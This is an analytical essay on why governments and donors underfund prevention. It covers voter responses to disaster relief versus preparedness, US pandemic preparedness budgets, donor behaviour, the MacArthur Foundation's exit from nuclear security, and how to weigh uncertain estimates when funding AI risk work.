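Mathews worried about how voters would react to a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters reward politicians for preparing for disasters or for helping afterwards. They combined results from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with data on disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness in the country's 3,141 counties, leaving out Alaska because it does not report votes by county. Relief spending included grants to families and payments to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness spending included flood defences, earthquake planning and firefighter training.

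Their main equation was, in simplified form:

vote = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote

"Vote" is the share won by the president's party in a county. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as a long Republican tradition or a location on a hurricane coast. The year effect accounts for national conditions such as the economy. Damage and spending are measured per person over the three years before the election. Both are on a logarithmic scale because a few counties received far more than the rest. The coefficients β₂ and β₃ measure how the vote changes when a county gets more relief or preparedness money than usual.

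| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985 to 2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Change in the vote for the president's party when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | Up 0.77 percentage points | No detectable gain |
| Effect on later disaster damage | None detectable | 1% more spending reduces damage by about 0.1% |

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a president's party gains one vote for about every $27,000 of relief spending. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could also reject the hypothesis that the two kinds of spending win equally many votes, so imprecise data alone does not explain the result.

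Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness spending by examining whether counties that received more of it suffered less damage in the next election cycle. A 1% increase in this spending over two cycles cost about $6.7 million nationally and reduced damage by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The benefits continue in later cycles but shrink as flood walls decay. Assuming 6% depreciation and 4% interest a year, they estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending avoids about $15 of damage in total.

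The $15 return is a rough estimate, and the statistical margin of error around the 0.105% gives a range of about $3 to $27. Even $3 would be a good return, but the grants may not have produced all of it, because the money was not distributed at random. A county with competent officials might win more grants and also enforce its building codes better, in which case the grants would get credit for damage that the codes prevented. Healy and Malhotra also warn that $15 is an average, and that the next project funded could do less good. The figure comes from storms, floods and other disasters common enough to compare across thousands of counties, so it doesn't measure the return on pandemic or asteroid defence.

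Healy and Malhotra checked several explanations for why voters rewarded only relief. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones, so confusion about which president deserved the credit doesn't seem to be the reason. Large projects did no better than small ones. Spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, which counts against the idea that voters forget. The form of the relief did matter, since only direct payments to people won votes, and work that helped a whole town, such as clearing debris, won none.

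Healy and Malhotra could not measure news coverage, so voters may never have heard about most preparedness projects. There is a little evidence for this from Project Impact, a programme in which the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each in the late 1990s to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. In the 2000 election the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in counties with a funded community than elsewhere, relative to 1996. The communities may have differed in other ways, so Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint that voters reward prevention when they can see it. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. Officials there credited the programme with limiting the damage.

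On the political science website Good Authority, Malhotra later used the 2009 results to explain why the United States was so badly prepared for a pandemic. His explanation seems plausible, but it applies a finding about local disaster spending to a national programme with no obvious link to any particular county.

### Do voters dislike prevention?

Voters might have good reasons for not rewarding prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. These voters know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them anyway and would punish them for spending more.

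Voters can have good reason to punish prevention spending if some politicians profit from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 out of 100 mayors are honest and build a flood wall only when the town needs one, which is 20% of the time. The other 20 take bribes from builders and always build. Voters can't tell whether a wall is needed. Of the 36 mayors who build one (16 honest and 20 corrupt), 56% are corrupt, while every mayor who doesn't build is honest. Voters may therefore be right to vote out a mayor who builds a wall, even though they want one when it is needed. Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs will then build too few walls.

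A model can show only that something could happen. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports research which found that voters are less willing to pay for prevention when their leaders seem likely to benefit personally. If so, better evidence that a measure is needed could make them more willing, because they would have less reason to suspect a bribe. Electoral pressure could then lead governments to demand more evidence rather than less.

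More recent surveys suggest that voters favour prevention more than their votes imply. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20% wanted the opposite. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

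They then asked people to rate imaginary governors running for re-election. One had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster prevention, and another had declined to. A second pair had made the same choices about relief. Spending on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

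They also looked at real votes, because these answers might not reflect how people vote. American state legislatures put 11 measures purely about disaster preparedness to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022, and voters approved 82% of them. Voters approved 75% of all measures that legislatures put to them over a similar period. With only 11 cases, the difference is less than one measure, but voters clearly don't routinely reject prevention.

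Gilens and colleagues argue that Healy and Malhotra wrongly inferred voters' preferences from their votes. People may like prevention but hear much less about it than about relief. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Short concludes in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention.

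That advice may be too optimistic. Everyone in the experiment learned exactly what the governor had spent, but a real governor has to get voters' attention first. Gilens and colleagues also defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", without mentioning that it might fail. Their results are good evidence that voters like the idea of prevention, but the experiment did not test how much proof voters want that a particular measure works.

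### The $88.2 billion request

Congress did not act on the Biden administration's autumn 2021 proposal to spend $65 billion over seven to ten years preparing for pandemics, according to The Hill's *Biden proposes $81.7 billion in spending to prepare for future pandemics*. This should have been the ideal time to get money for prevention, since every voter had lived through COVID-19. In March 2022, lawmakers also removed about $15 billion for COVID-19 vaccines, tests and treatments from a spending bill, then argued about how to pay for them.

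The administration responded by asking for more. The White House's *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022) sets out a request for $88.2 billion over five years:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Developing and manufacturing vaccines, treatments, tests and protective equipment | 40.0 |
| Laboratories, disease surveillance and public health staff | 28.0 |
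| Research on vaccines and treatments | 12.1 |
| Preparedness abroad | 6.5 |
| Regulators who assess new medical products | 1.6 |

One aim was to have effective vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The request was large for prevention, but two of the relief laws that Congress passed in 2020 and 2021 together cost about $4 trillion, more than 40 times as much. Both laws sent cheques directly to households, the kind of spending that won votes in Healy and Malhotra's data.

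Congress never enacted the five-year package. By March 2023 the administration had cut its request to $20 billion over five years, according to Government Executive's *Coronavirus Roundup* (2023). A year later, the *FY 2025 President's Request* from ASPR, the federal agency responsible for preparing for health emergencies, repeated that figure.

Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in 2022, which created a White House office to coordinate preparedness. But the office had no director after Donald Trump's second inauguration, according to Think Global Health. The main laws authorising federal preparedness programmes expired in 2023. On 24 November 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced a bill to renew them (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026).

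Annual budgets have continued to fund preparedness, but at a much lower level than health agencies want. In July 2026 the agencies published a plan that would cost $53.5 billion over three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The plan would cost $17.8 billion a year, almost the same annual rate as the 2022 request, although the new plan also covers chemical and nuclear threats. ASPR based the figures on its professional judgement. Prashant Yadav, an expert on medical supplies at the Council on Foreign Relations, complained to CIDRAP that the plan sets no clear priorities for agencies if Congress funds only part of it.

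### Why did 1976 get its money so quickly?

In 1976 Congress took about three weeks to fund a programme against a virus that had killed one person. After COVID-19 had killed about a million Americans, Congress did not fund the proposed package despite more than four years of requests. If politicians only needed convincing that a danger was real, we would expect Congress to have funded the later package more readily.

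Cost is part of the explanation. Ford's $135 million would be less than $1 billion in today's money, around a hundredth of the 2022 request. Congress was also more divided in 2022 and had just spent trillions of dollars on the pandemic. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the contrast is due to fear of blame.

But Ford also faced a named virus, a vaccine that manufacturers knew how to make, and the prospect of a pandemic within months. If people had died while he did nothing, everyone would have known whom to blame. A member of Congress who voted against new laboratories in 2022 faced no such risk, because the next pandemic might come in 20 years and nobody could prove that they would have stopped it.

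Voters' attention to disasters also fades. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern, according to polls cited by Healy and Malhotra. The questions differed, but wording probably doesn't explain such a large drop. After Katrina, Californians also approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, even in places that would get little of the money. Experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" before the hurricane, so Katrina mainly drew public attention to a known risk.

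Fear of blame helps explain why governments act on weak evidence when a threat is vivid and close and officials can do something visible about it. Airport security after the attacks of September 2001 is an example. A laboratory that might detect an unknown disease in 2045 addresses a threat that is neither vivid nor close, and it can go unfunded even if the evidence for it is better.

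## Why do donors want impact they can attribute to their own gifts?

Voters give politicians little credit for disasters that never happen, and donors who pay for prevention similarly struggle to see what their gifts achieved. A donor who buys mosquito nets can get a report on the villages that received them, but one who funds talks between nuclear powers can at best see that another year has passed without a nuclear war. There would probably have been no war that year anyway, so the donor can't tell whether the talks made a difference.

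Donors might want impact they can attribute to their own gifts for three reasons. Some enjoy giving and like to see a result. Some feel a duty not to waste money that could do good elsewhere. And a foundation may need results to learn which grants work because, as Reich points out, it has no voters or customers to correct it.

These motives lead to different demands. A donor who wants satisfaction may need only a photograph of a healthy child. A donor with a sense of duty needs a good estimate of what the gift will change, but does not need personal credit. A foundation that wants to learn needs results it can trace soon enough to affect its next grants, so it might choose a small result next year over a much larger one in 30 years.

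### What moves ordinary donors

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested how people respond to a single victim and to statistics. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and read about her poverty. Others read that food shortages were affecting millions of Africans.

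In the first experiment, with 121 people, the researchers told half of the participants beforehand that people tend to react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Participants who weren't told this gave an average of $2.83 in response to Rokia's story and $1.17 in response to the statistics. Those who were told gave $1.36 and $1.26. In another experiment, with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for a single victim but doesn't create sympathy for large numbers of victims.

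Other researchers later failed to reproduce the result of their first experiment, which had only about 30 people in each group. When those researchers pooled the published experiments and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive findings, they found that identifying a victim made almost no difference to giving.

People in the experiments also learned how many were hungry, but not whether the charity could help them. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2014) tested the effect of including such evidence in real fundraising letters. Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that advises small lenders in poor countries, sent 34,673 requests to past donors in June 2007 and October 2008. Each donor received a randomly assigned version of the letter.

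One version of the charity's 2007 letter told the story of Sebastiana, a widow in the Andes with nine children and a $64 loan, and ended with her young son running up to hug her. Another version replaced that ending with a paragraph about scientific studies in Peru, which had found that the charity's programme raised women's profits. Some of the 2008 letters described a randomised trial and reported that profits were 16% higher.

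On average, the evidence had no detectable effect on giving. The share of people who gave was 0.4 percentage points lower with the evidence and the average gift was $1.92 higher, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

Karlan and Wood then separated people who had previously given at least $100 from those who had given less. Among recent donors, who were more likely to open the envelope, the large donors gave $12.98 more per letter when it contained evidence, in a group that averaged about $92. The small donors became 1.4 percentage points less likely to give, from about 27.5%.

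Their explanation is that people give for two reasons, altruism and "warm glow", the pleasure of having given. In their model, a donor chooses a gift g to maximise:

c + β × A(γ × g) + (1 − β) × e × W(g)

Here c is the money the donor keeps and γ is how effective the donor thinks the charity is. A is the satisfaction the donor gets from the good the gift does, and it grows with the size of the gift. W is the warm glow, which equals 1 if the gift passes some small threshold and 0 otherwise. The donor's emotional attachment to the charity is e, and β measures how much the donor cares about results compared with warm glow.

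Evidence raises γ but may lower e, because a paragraph about research is less moving than an emotional appeal. A donor with a β of 1 will therefore give more, while a donor with a β of 0 will give the same amount or stop giving. Small gifts should come mostly from donors with a β of 0, since a small gift is enough for them to feel the warm glow. Sixty-four of the donations in the data were for exactly one dollar, which can cost a charity more than a dollar to process.

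The results fit the model but are not strong evidence for it. The differences appeared only among recent donors, and chance alone would produce a change as large as the one among small donors about one time in 12. People who give $100 may also be richer or better educated than smaller donors, and Karlan and Wood could check this only with averages for each postal area. The 2007 letters with evidence also left out the happy ending, so small donors may have been reacting to its absence rather than to the science.

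Karlan and Wood also describe a laboratory experiment by Crumpler and Grossman (2008) that isolates warm glow more cleanly. For every dollar that participants gave to a charity, the experimenters cut their own donation to it by a dollar. Most participants gave anyway, even though their gifts had no effect on how much the charity received.

Other research suggests that people do care about efficiency but judge it by rough signs. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four older experiments with 1,403 Americans recruited online. Participants preferred charities that seemed to waste less on overheads (an effect size of 0.70, where researchers usually call 0.5 medium), charities with lower past costs (0.59), and charities that helped their own group or country (0.52). They also preferred to split their money between charities. Low overheads are poor evidence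 of good results, because a charity can spend little on overheads and still run a useless programme.

Donors in general do not demand rigorous evidence. Americans alone give more than $500 billion a year to charity, and GiveWell's $427 million would be less than 0.1% of that even if Americans gave all of it. Only a small group of donors and foundations demands trials, and warm glow probably doesn't explain why, since people can get it without reading a cost-effectiveness analysis.

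### Feedback that foundations can trust

A foundation learns about its grants mainly from its grantees, who have good reason to report success. The Hewlett Foundation had this problem with its Nuclear Security Initiative, which made 128 grants worth $24.7 million over the seven years ending in 2014. Its staff set more than 100 policy targets, many for new treaties or agreements, and judged that over 80% of the grants had met their targets. Hewlett hired the consultancy ORS Impact to evaluate the programme. *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), ORS Impact's report, questioned how candid the grantees had been, since a grantee that admitted failure could lose its next grant.

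The initiative's best-known success was New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which the US Senate approved in December 2010. Hewlett had paid for advocacy and communications in a field where most funding went to research. It also gave money to the Ploughshares Fund, which coordinated the campaign for the treaty. Many of the people ORS Impact interviewed credited this approach with helping to win the vote. But many did not know that Hewlett's grants had allowed Ploughshares to coordinate the campaign, and Hewlett's staff had not sought the credit.

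The consultants thought Hewlett's money was probably not the only reason the treaty passed, and the interviews cannot establish how much the money mattered. Of the 35 people interviewed, 22 were grantees or Hewlett's own staff and advisers, who had reasons to think well of the programme.

ORS Impact also thought Hewlett had paid too much attention to final results. Grantees at first described their work on relations between the United States and China as stalled. When the interviewers asked more questions, the same people described real progress, such as the beginnings of a common language for discussing nuclear security. ORS Impact recommended setting targets for intermediate steps like this. Within a few years, such targets would give a foundation the feedback it needs in order to learn. But they provide no evidence about whether a common language makes nuclear war less likely, so someone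 still has to judge that.

### Two funders and 100 deaths

Suppose a programme averts 100 deaths only if two funders, A and B, both pay for it. How many deaths does each funder avert?

Under counterfactual counting, funder A gets credit for saving all 100 people, because without A nobody would have been saved. The same is true of funder B. Both calculations are correct, but they add up to 200 people saved when there were only 100 to save.

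The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another method in 1953. Imagine the funders joining one at a time, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

Shapley value of funder i = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of funders, S is the group that joined before funder i, and v is the number of deaths a group can avert. The sum covers all n! orders in which the funders could join.

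| Order of joining | Deaths averted when A joins | Deaths averted when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 100 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 |

Shapley values always add up to the total impact, so no averted death is counted twice. This can change which programme donors choose. Suppose A and B each give $300,000 to a programme that needs both gifts and averts 100 deaths, and that each could instead avert a death for every $4,000 spent on mosquito nets. Counterfactual counting credits each donor with all 100 averted deaths, at $3,000 per death, so both approve the programme. Shapley values credit each donor with 50, at $6,000 per death, so both correctly choose the nets, which would avert 150 deaths for the same combined $600,000.

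Shapley values can also mislead funders. If A has already paid and cannot get its money back, B's $300,000 will avert 100 deaths if spent on the programme but only 75 if spent on nets. B should fund the programme, even though its Shapley value still implies a cost of $6,000 per death averted, compared with $4,000 for nets. Counterfactual counting is better for a funder deciding alone when the other funders' choices are fixed, while Shapley values are more useful for funders planning together or dividing the credit afterwards.

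Counterfactual counting can also give too little credit. If either funder would have paid for the whole programme alone, removing one of them changes nothing, so neither gets any credit even though the programme averted 100 deaths. The Shapley value is again 50 each. The vote on New START had this structure. The treaty needed 65 votes, two-thirds of the 97 senators who voted, and it got 71. Any one supporter could have voted against it without changing the result, so by counterfactual counting none of the 71 votes made a difference.

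Prevention usually has more contributors than this, and they depend on each other in more complicated ways. A researcher finds a way to verify a treaty, a campaigner explains it to senators, a foundation pays both of them, and a president decides whether to negotiate. With ten contributors there are 1,024 possible combinations, including the one with nobody in it, and a Shapley calculation requires knowing what each combination would have achieved. Only one of those combinations happened, so we can observe only one result. With nuclear war, even what all ten achieved together is unclear, because nobody knows whether there would have been a war without them.

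Some funders have therefore given up claiming credit. N Square, a collaboration set up by five nuclear funders including the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations, explains in *AFTER EIGHT* that it never presumed it could have "a directly attributable impact" on the spread of nuclear weapons. It tried instead to improve how people in the field work together. This approach is honest, but it makes it hard to tell whether the money was well spent.

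### MacArthur's "Big Bet"

The MacArthur Foundation began its nuclear programme in 1984. Over four decades it made nearly 2,000 grants totalling about $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. In 2015 it turned this work into a "Big Bet", its name for a time-limited programme that aims at transformative change.

ORS Impact's *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020) counts 228 MacArthur grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million. The grants paid for research, training, advice to officials and unofficial talks between countries. The ultimate goal was for every country to stop producing the highly enriched uranium and plutonium that can fuel nuclear weapons, and eliminate existing stocks. MacArthur's staff expected a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on these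 materials by 2030.

MacArthur's board endorsed this plan in December 2015. Nine months earlier, ORS Impact had warned Hewlett about setting goals that were too ambitious for the time available. From 2017, MacArthur employed ORS Impact to evaluate its own programme.

They found that grantees had helped bring about the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and American funding for research on submarines that run on less dangerous uranium. The grantees had also worked on storing nuclear material in Finland and on what Japan could do with its surplus plutonium. Their meetings kept American experts and officials talking to people in other countries when relations between governments were poor.

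But the wider situation had worsened. The Trump administration had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran, the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly over each other's territory to check on their forces. ORS Impact judged the system of treaties and norms "considerably weaker" than when the programme started. It found no clear "line of sight" to the goals for 2025 and 2030, meaning that progress so far did not make those goals likely to be met.

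The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* summarises ORS Impact's evaluation as finding that grantees had a "significant impact" on reducing nuclear risk. ORS Impact was more guarded and described much of the diplomatic progress as palliative, meaning that it slowed a decline rather than reversing it.

A palliative effect could still be very valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the annual chance of a nuclear war rose from 0.5% to 0.8% during the programme, but would have risen to 0.81% without it. If such a war would kill 100 million people, the grants would save 10,000 lives a year in expectation. At about $17 million a year, that is $1,700 per life, below the $4,000 limit. Nobody could detect a difference of 0.01 percentage points, and an evaluator comparing the risk at the beginning and end of the programme would see only that it had grown.

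The effect might equally have been a hundredth of that size, or zero. ORS Impact could not tell, because it could not observe the same five years without the grants. It suggested that the political situation, gaps in the data, or flaws in MacArthur's plan might explain the limited progress. The MacArthur Foundation also says that the evaluation tested whether this strategy would reach its goals on time, and warns readers against using it to judge the whole nuclear field.

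### The exit

After reviewing the programme in late 2020, MacArthur decided to leave the field. It told grantees in February 2021 and promised a final $30 million over three years. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme, called it a hard decision, made because MacArthur could not see how its grants would achieve the programme's goal.

According to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), MacArthur had been providing about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that private donors spent on nuclear issues each year. Toma, who led an association of peace and security funders, predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but expected the total to fall by only about $5 million a year after 2023 because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give around $10 million a year.

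A fall of $5 million is about a tenth of the total, which seems too small to cause a massive brain drain by itself. It could still seriously harm particular organisations, because MacArthur supported several that had few other large funders, and a new donor might not choose the same ones. The field may also have lost more than $5 million. If Longview would have started its programme even if MacArthur had stayed, MacArthur's exit cost the field the full $15 million a year.

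Later evidence suggests that the field was harmed but did not collapse. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Nearly half of the ten established organisations that received money to keep them going had found at least some replacement funding, but most still worried about the future. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. Joan Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, described painful staff cuts and expected some organisations to close.

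Critics thought the timing was bad. The arms control expert Michael Krepon pointed out in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that American relations with China and Russia were already strained. Rohlfing also noted that MacArthur's new president was reviewing its priorities, and thought the foundation's leaders had come to know less about nuclear issues since the Cold War. If that is right, the evaluation may have mattered less to the decision than MacArthur's statements suggest. Rohlfing did not claim to speak for MacArthur, and both explanations could be true.

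Donors also have a statistical reason to be wary of judging such a programme after five years. In the early 1990s the MacArthur Foundation's grantees contributed to the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, through which the United States helped former Soviet countries secure and dismantle their weapons. The foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* ranks the program among the biggest policy successes its grants contributed to. If a good nuclear programme has one success of that size every 15 years on average, at random times, the chance of seeing none in a given five-year period is about 72%. A useless programme would have none either, so five years without a major success is only weak evidence that a programme is failing.

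MacArthur's defenders reasonably reply that a foundation cannot wait forever for a success that may never come. MacArthur designed the Big Bets to end and planned a review halfway through. In Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*, the foundation argues that it has to end programmes to change with the times and support a more diverse set of grantees. Conditions had also changed since 2015. Private groups can give advice and arrange meetings, but they cannot do much about a president who does not want treaties. MacArthur gave its grantees nearly three years' notice, whereas other funders had found Hewlett's exit abrupt and secretive.

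Even so, the MacArthur Foundation acknowledges that it ended the programme earlier than planned. One lesson its staff drew was that a funder should have a definite plan for leaving from the start and communicate it clearly.

The desire to learn seems to explain MacArthur's behaviour better than warm glow does. It paid outsiders to examine its work, published their unflattering findings and acted on them. But it asked whether the programme would reach a particular goal by a particular date. A donor with a duty to use scarce money well would ask whether another $15 million a year would do more good in nuclear security or elsewhere. MacArthur's stated reasons for leaving do not include that comparison, even though a programme can miss an enormous goal and still be the best use of the money.

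## Are trial-based standards too strict for work on AI risk?

MacArthur left nuclear security because it could not see how its grants would lead to its goal. Funders of AI safety have much the same problem, but they are spending more each year. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and keep them under control, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

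No trial has shown that research on AI risk makes a catastrophe less likely. If an AI catastrophe would kill five billion people, $10 billion of spending would have to lower its probability by 0.05 percentage points to meet the global health limit of $4,000 per death averted. Spending $157 million would have to lower it by about 0.0008 points, or one in 127,000, and nobody could detect a change that small. To support this work, a funder has to stop requiring trials of the final result and decide how far to trust an estimate.

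### Why large estimates deserve suspicion

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, made the best-known case for strictness. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who rank charities by estimated value per dollar and ignore how rough the estimates are. He compared this to preferring a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, avoids this mistake by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. With the same ten reviews added, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70.

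Charity estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of their likely error instead. He also needed a prior, meaning what a funder believes about programmes of this kind before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then:

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the mean of the prior and s is its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The estimate is x, and e is the standard deviation of its error. The result is an average of m and x that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

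Suppose a funder measures programmes as multiples of the good that cash does, and its prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. An advocate claims that a programme is 1,000 times as good as cash, with a standard error of 1,000. If each figure is weighted by the inverse of its variance, the prior gets a weight of one quarter and the advocate's estimate gets one millionth. The adjusted estimate is 0.251 / 0.250001, or about 1.004, so the claim barely changes the funder's view of the programme.

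Under this model, a bigger claim can be worth less. With a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X with an error of X, the formula gives an adjusted estimate of X / (X² + 1). That is about 0.1 when X is 10 and 0.001 when X is 1,000. Karnofsky used this result to answer "Pascal's Mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. Someone who gave every such threat a 0.01% chance of being true would have to pay whenever the threatened number of people was large enough. Under the formula, the value of paying shrinks as the threat grows.

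Karnofsky also had practical reasons. The more GiveWell investigated a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unjustified optimism it tended to find. If donors rewarded high estimates regardless of the evidence, a charity would do best by choosing a programme that looked cost-effective on paper and disclosing as little as possible about its own results.

### How much depends on the prior

Most charitable programmes do a modest amount of good and a few do an enormous amount, so their value probably fits a bell curve better on a scale in powers of ten. Suppose a typical programme is as good as cash and the standard deviation is one power of ten, so that about two-thirds of programmes are between a tenth and ten times as good. The advocate's estimate of 1,000 is 3 on this scale, and its error is 1.5, or a factor of about 32 in either direction. The formula gives (3/2.25) / (1 + 1/2.25), or 0.92,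 which means the programme is about 8 times as good as cash.

A funder that wants at least six times the value of cash would therefore reject the programme under the first prior and accept it under the second. The figure of 8 is a median, and the expected value is about 52 because there is a small chance that the programme is hundreds or thousands of times as good as cash. But the second prior is generous, since it gives a random programme an expected value of 14.

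Defenders of charities that work on existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, object that the bell-curve prior rules out great successes before anyone has looked for them. It places a programme 1,000 times as good as cash about 500 standard deviations from the mean. If such a programme existed, evaluators would have to measure its value to within about 3% before the formula gave it an estimated value of 6 times that of cash.

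History suggests that a very narrow prior is too sceptical. The campaign that eradicated smallpox cost about $300 million, and the disease had been killing around two million people a year. Counting only the deaths prevented in the first year, that is $150 per death in the prices of the time. A funder with such a prior would have dismissed an accurate forecast of this success. But an earlier campaign to eradicate malaria cost more and failed, so a funder who believed every such forecast would also have made a mistake.

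A simpler model assumes that an ambitious grant is 1,000 times as good as cash if the reasoning behind it is right, and otherwise achieves nothing. If there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is right, the grant's expected value is 10 times that of cash. The disagreement is then about how quickly claims become less believable as they get bigger. Big claims are worth less than small ones, as Karnofsky thought, if a claim that is ten times bigger is less than a tenth as likely to be true, and worth more if it is more than a tenth as likely.

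The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Karnofsky in the comments under GiveWell's article. Like Karnofsky, Ord adjusts estimates towards a prior, but he thinks that neither the bell curve nor its power-of-ten version fits extreme cases such as the mugging. He added that Karnofsky was really criticising bad calculations of expected value, not the goal of maximising it.

Funders can also lower an estimate too much. If analysts have already lowered it because such programmes usually disappoint, a funder who lowers it again for the same reason counts the same doubt twice. For example, GiveWell discounts the income benefits of mosquito nets by 70%, so a donor who shares its doubts about the underlying studies should not apply a second discount.

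### Precision without a trial

Karnofsky's formula gives an estimate more weight when any evidence, not only a trial, reduces its error. He particularly valued agreement between several unrelated lines of analysis. In the power-of-ten example, one estimate of 1,000 gave a median of 8. Two independent estimates of 1,000 would give 26, and four would give 83.

The value of asteroid surveys can be estimated fairly precisely without a trial. Astronomers spent roughly $100 million on surveys that ruled out an imminent impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Such impacts happen about once every 100 million years, so the chance of one in a given century is about one in a million. If a warning would have allowed a successful deflection, the surveys saved about 8,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is about three times the global health limit, but the estimate rests on craters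 and orbits that anyone can check.

AI risk has no comparable record of past catastrophes to check. Several people can make estimates, but these are independent only if they reason independently. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace much of the field's thinking to two small research groups founded in the early 2000s, and cite critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". Ten estimates from people who learned from the same essays may be little more informative than one. An estimate of what an AI safety grant achieves therefore deserves a much larger discount than one for an asteroid survey.

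### Thorstad's objections

In Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad*, Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, praised effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible using evidence and reason, for raising standards of evidence in philanthropy. But he sees its later turn towards existential risk as a move to work that does less good and has weaker evidence behind it.

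One of Thorstad's arguments, in "High Risk, Low Reward", is that surviving this century is worth less if extinction risk stays high, because humanity won't last long anyway. With a 20% chance of extinction in every century, humanity can expect to survive about four more. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% then adds only a tenth of a century to that expectation. If the risk drops to 0.01% per century after this one, the same cut adds about 200 centuries.

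People who claim astronomical benefits are assuming that humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk for a long time afterwards. Thorstad does not think they have good evidence for this. That is a serious problem for a funder whose case depends on trillions of future people, but it matters less to one who counts only people alive today. Thorstad replies to the second funder that existential risk is not very high and that the funded projects do little to reduce it.

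Thorstad also thinks some of this work has done harm. He blames lobbying about existential risk from AI for a backlash against all AI regulation, and says a California safety bill failed while deepfake pornography and fraud went without proper rules. The evidence is mixed. California's governor vetoed the safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, but he signed laws against sexually explicit deepfakes the same month. Pierson told Thorstad that, as an outsider, she saw ample support for work on other risks from AI.

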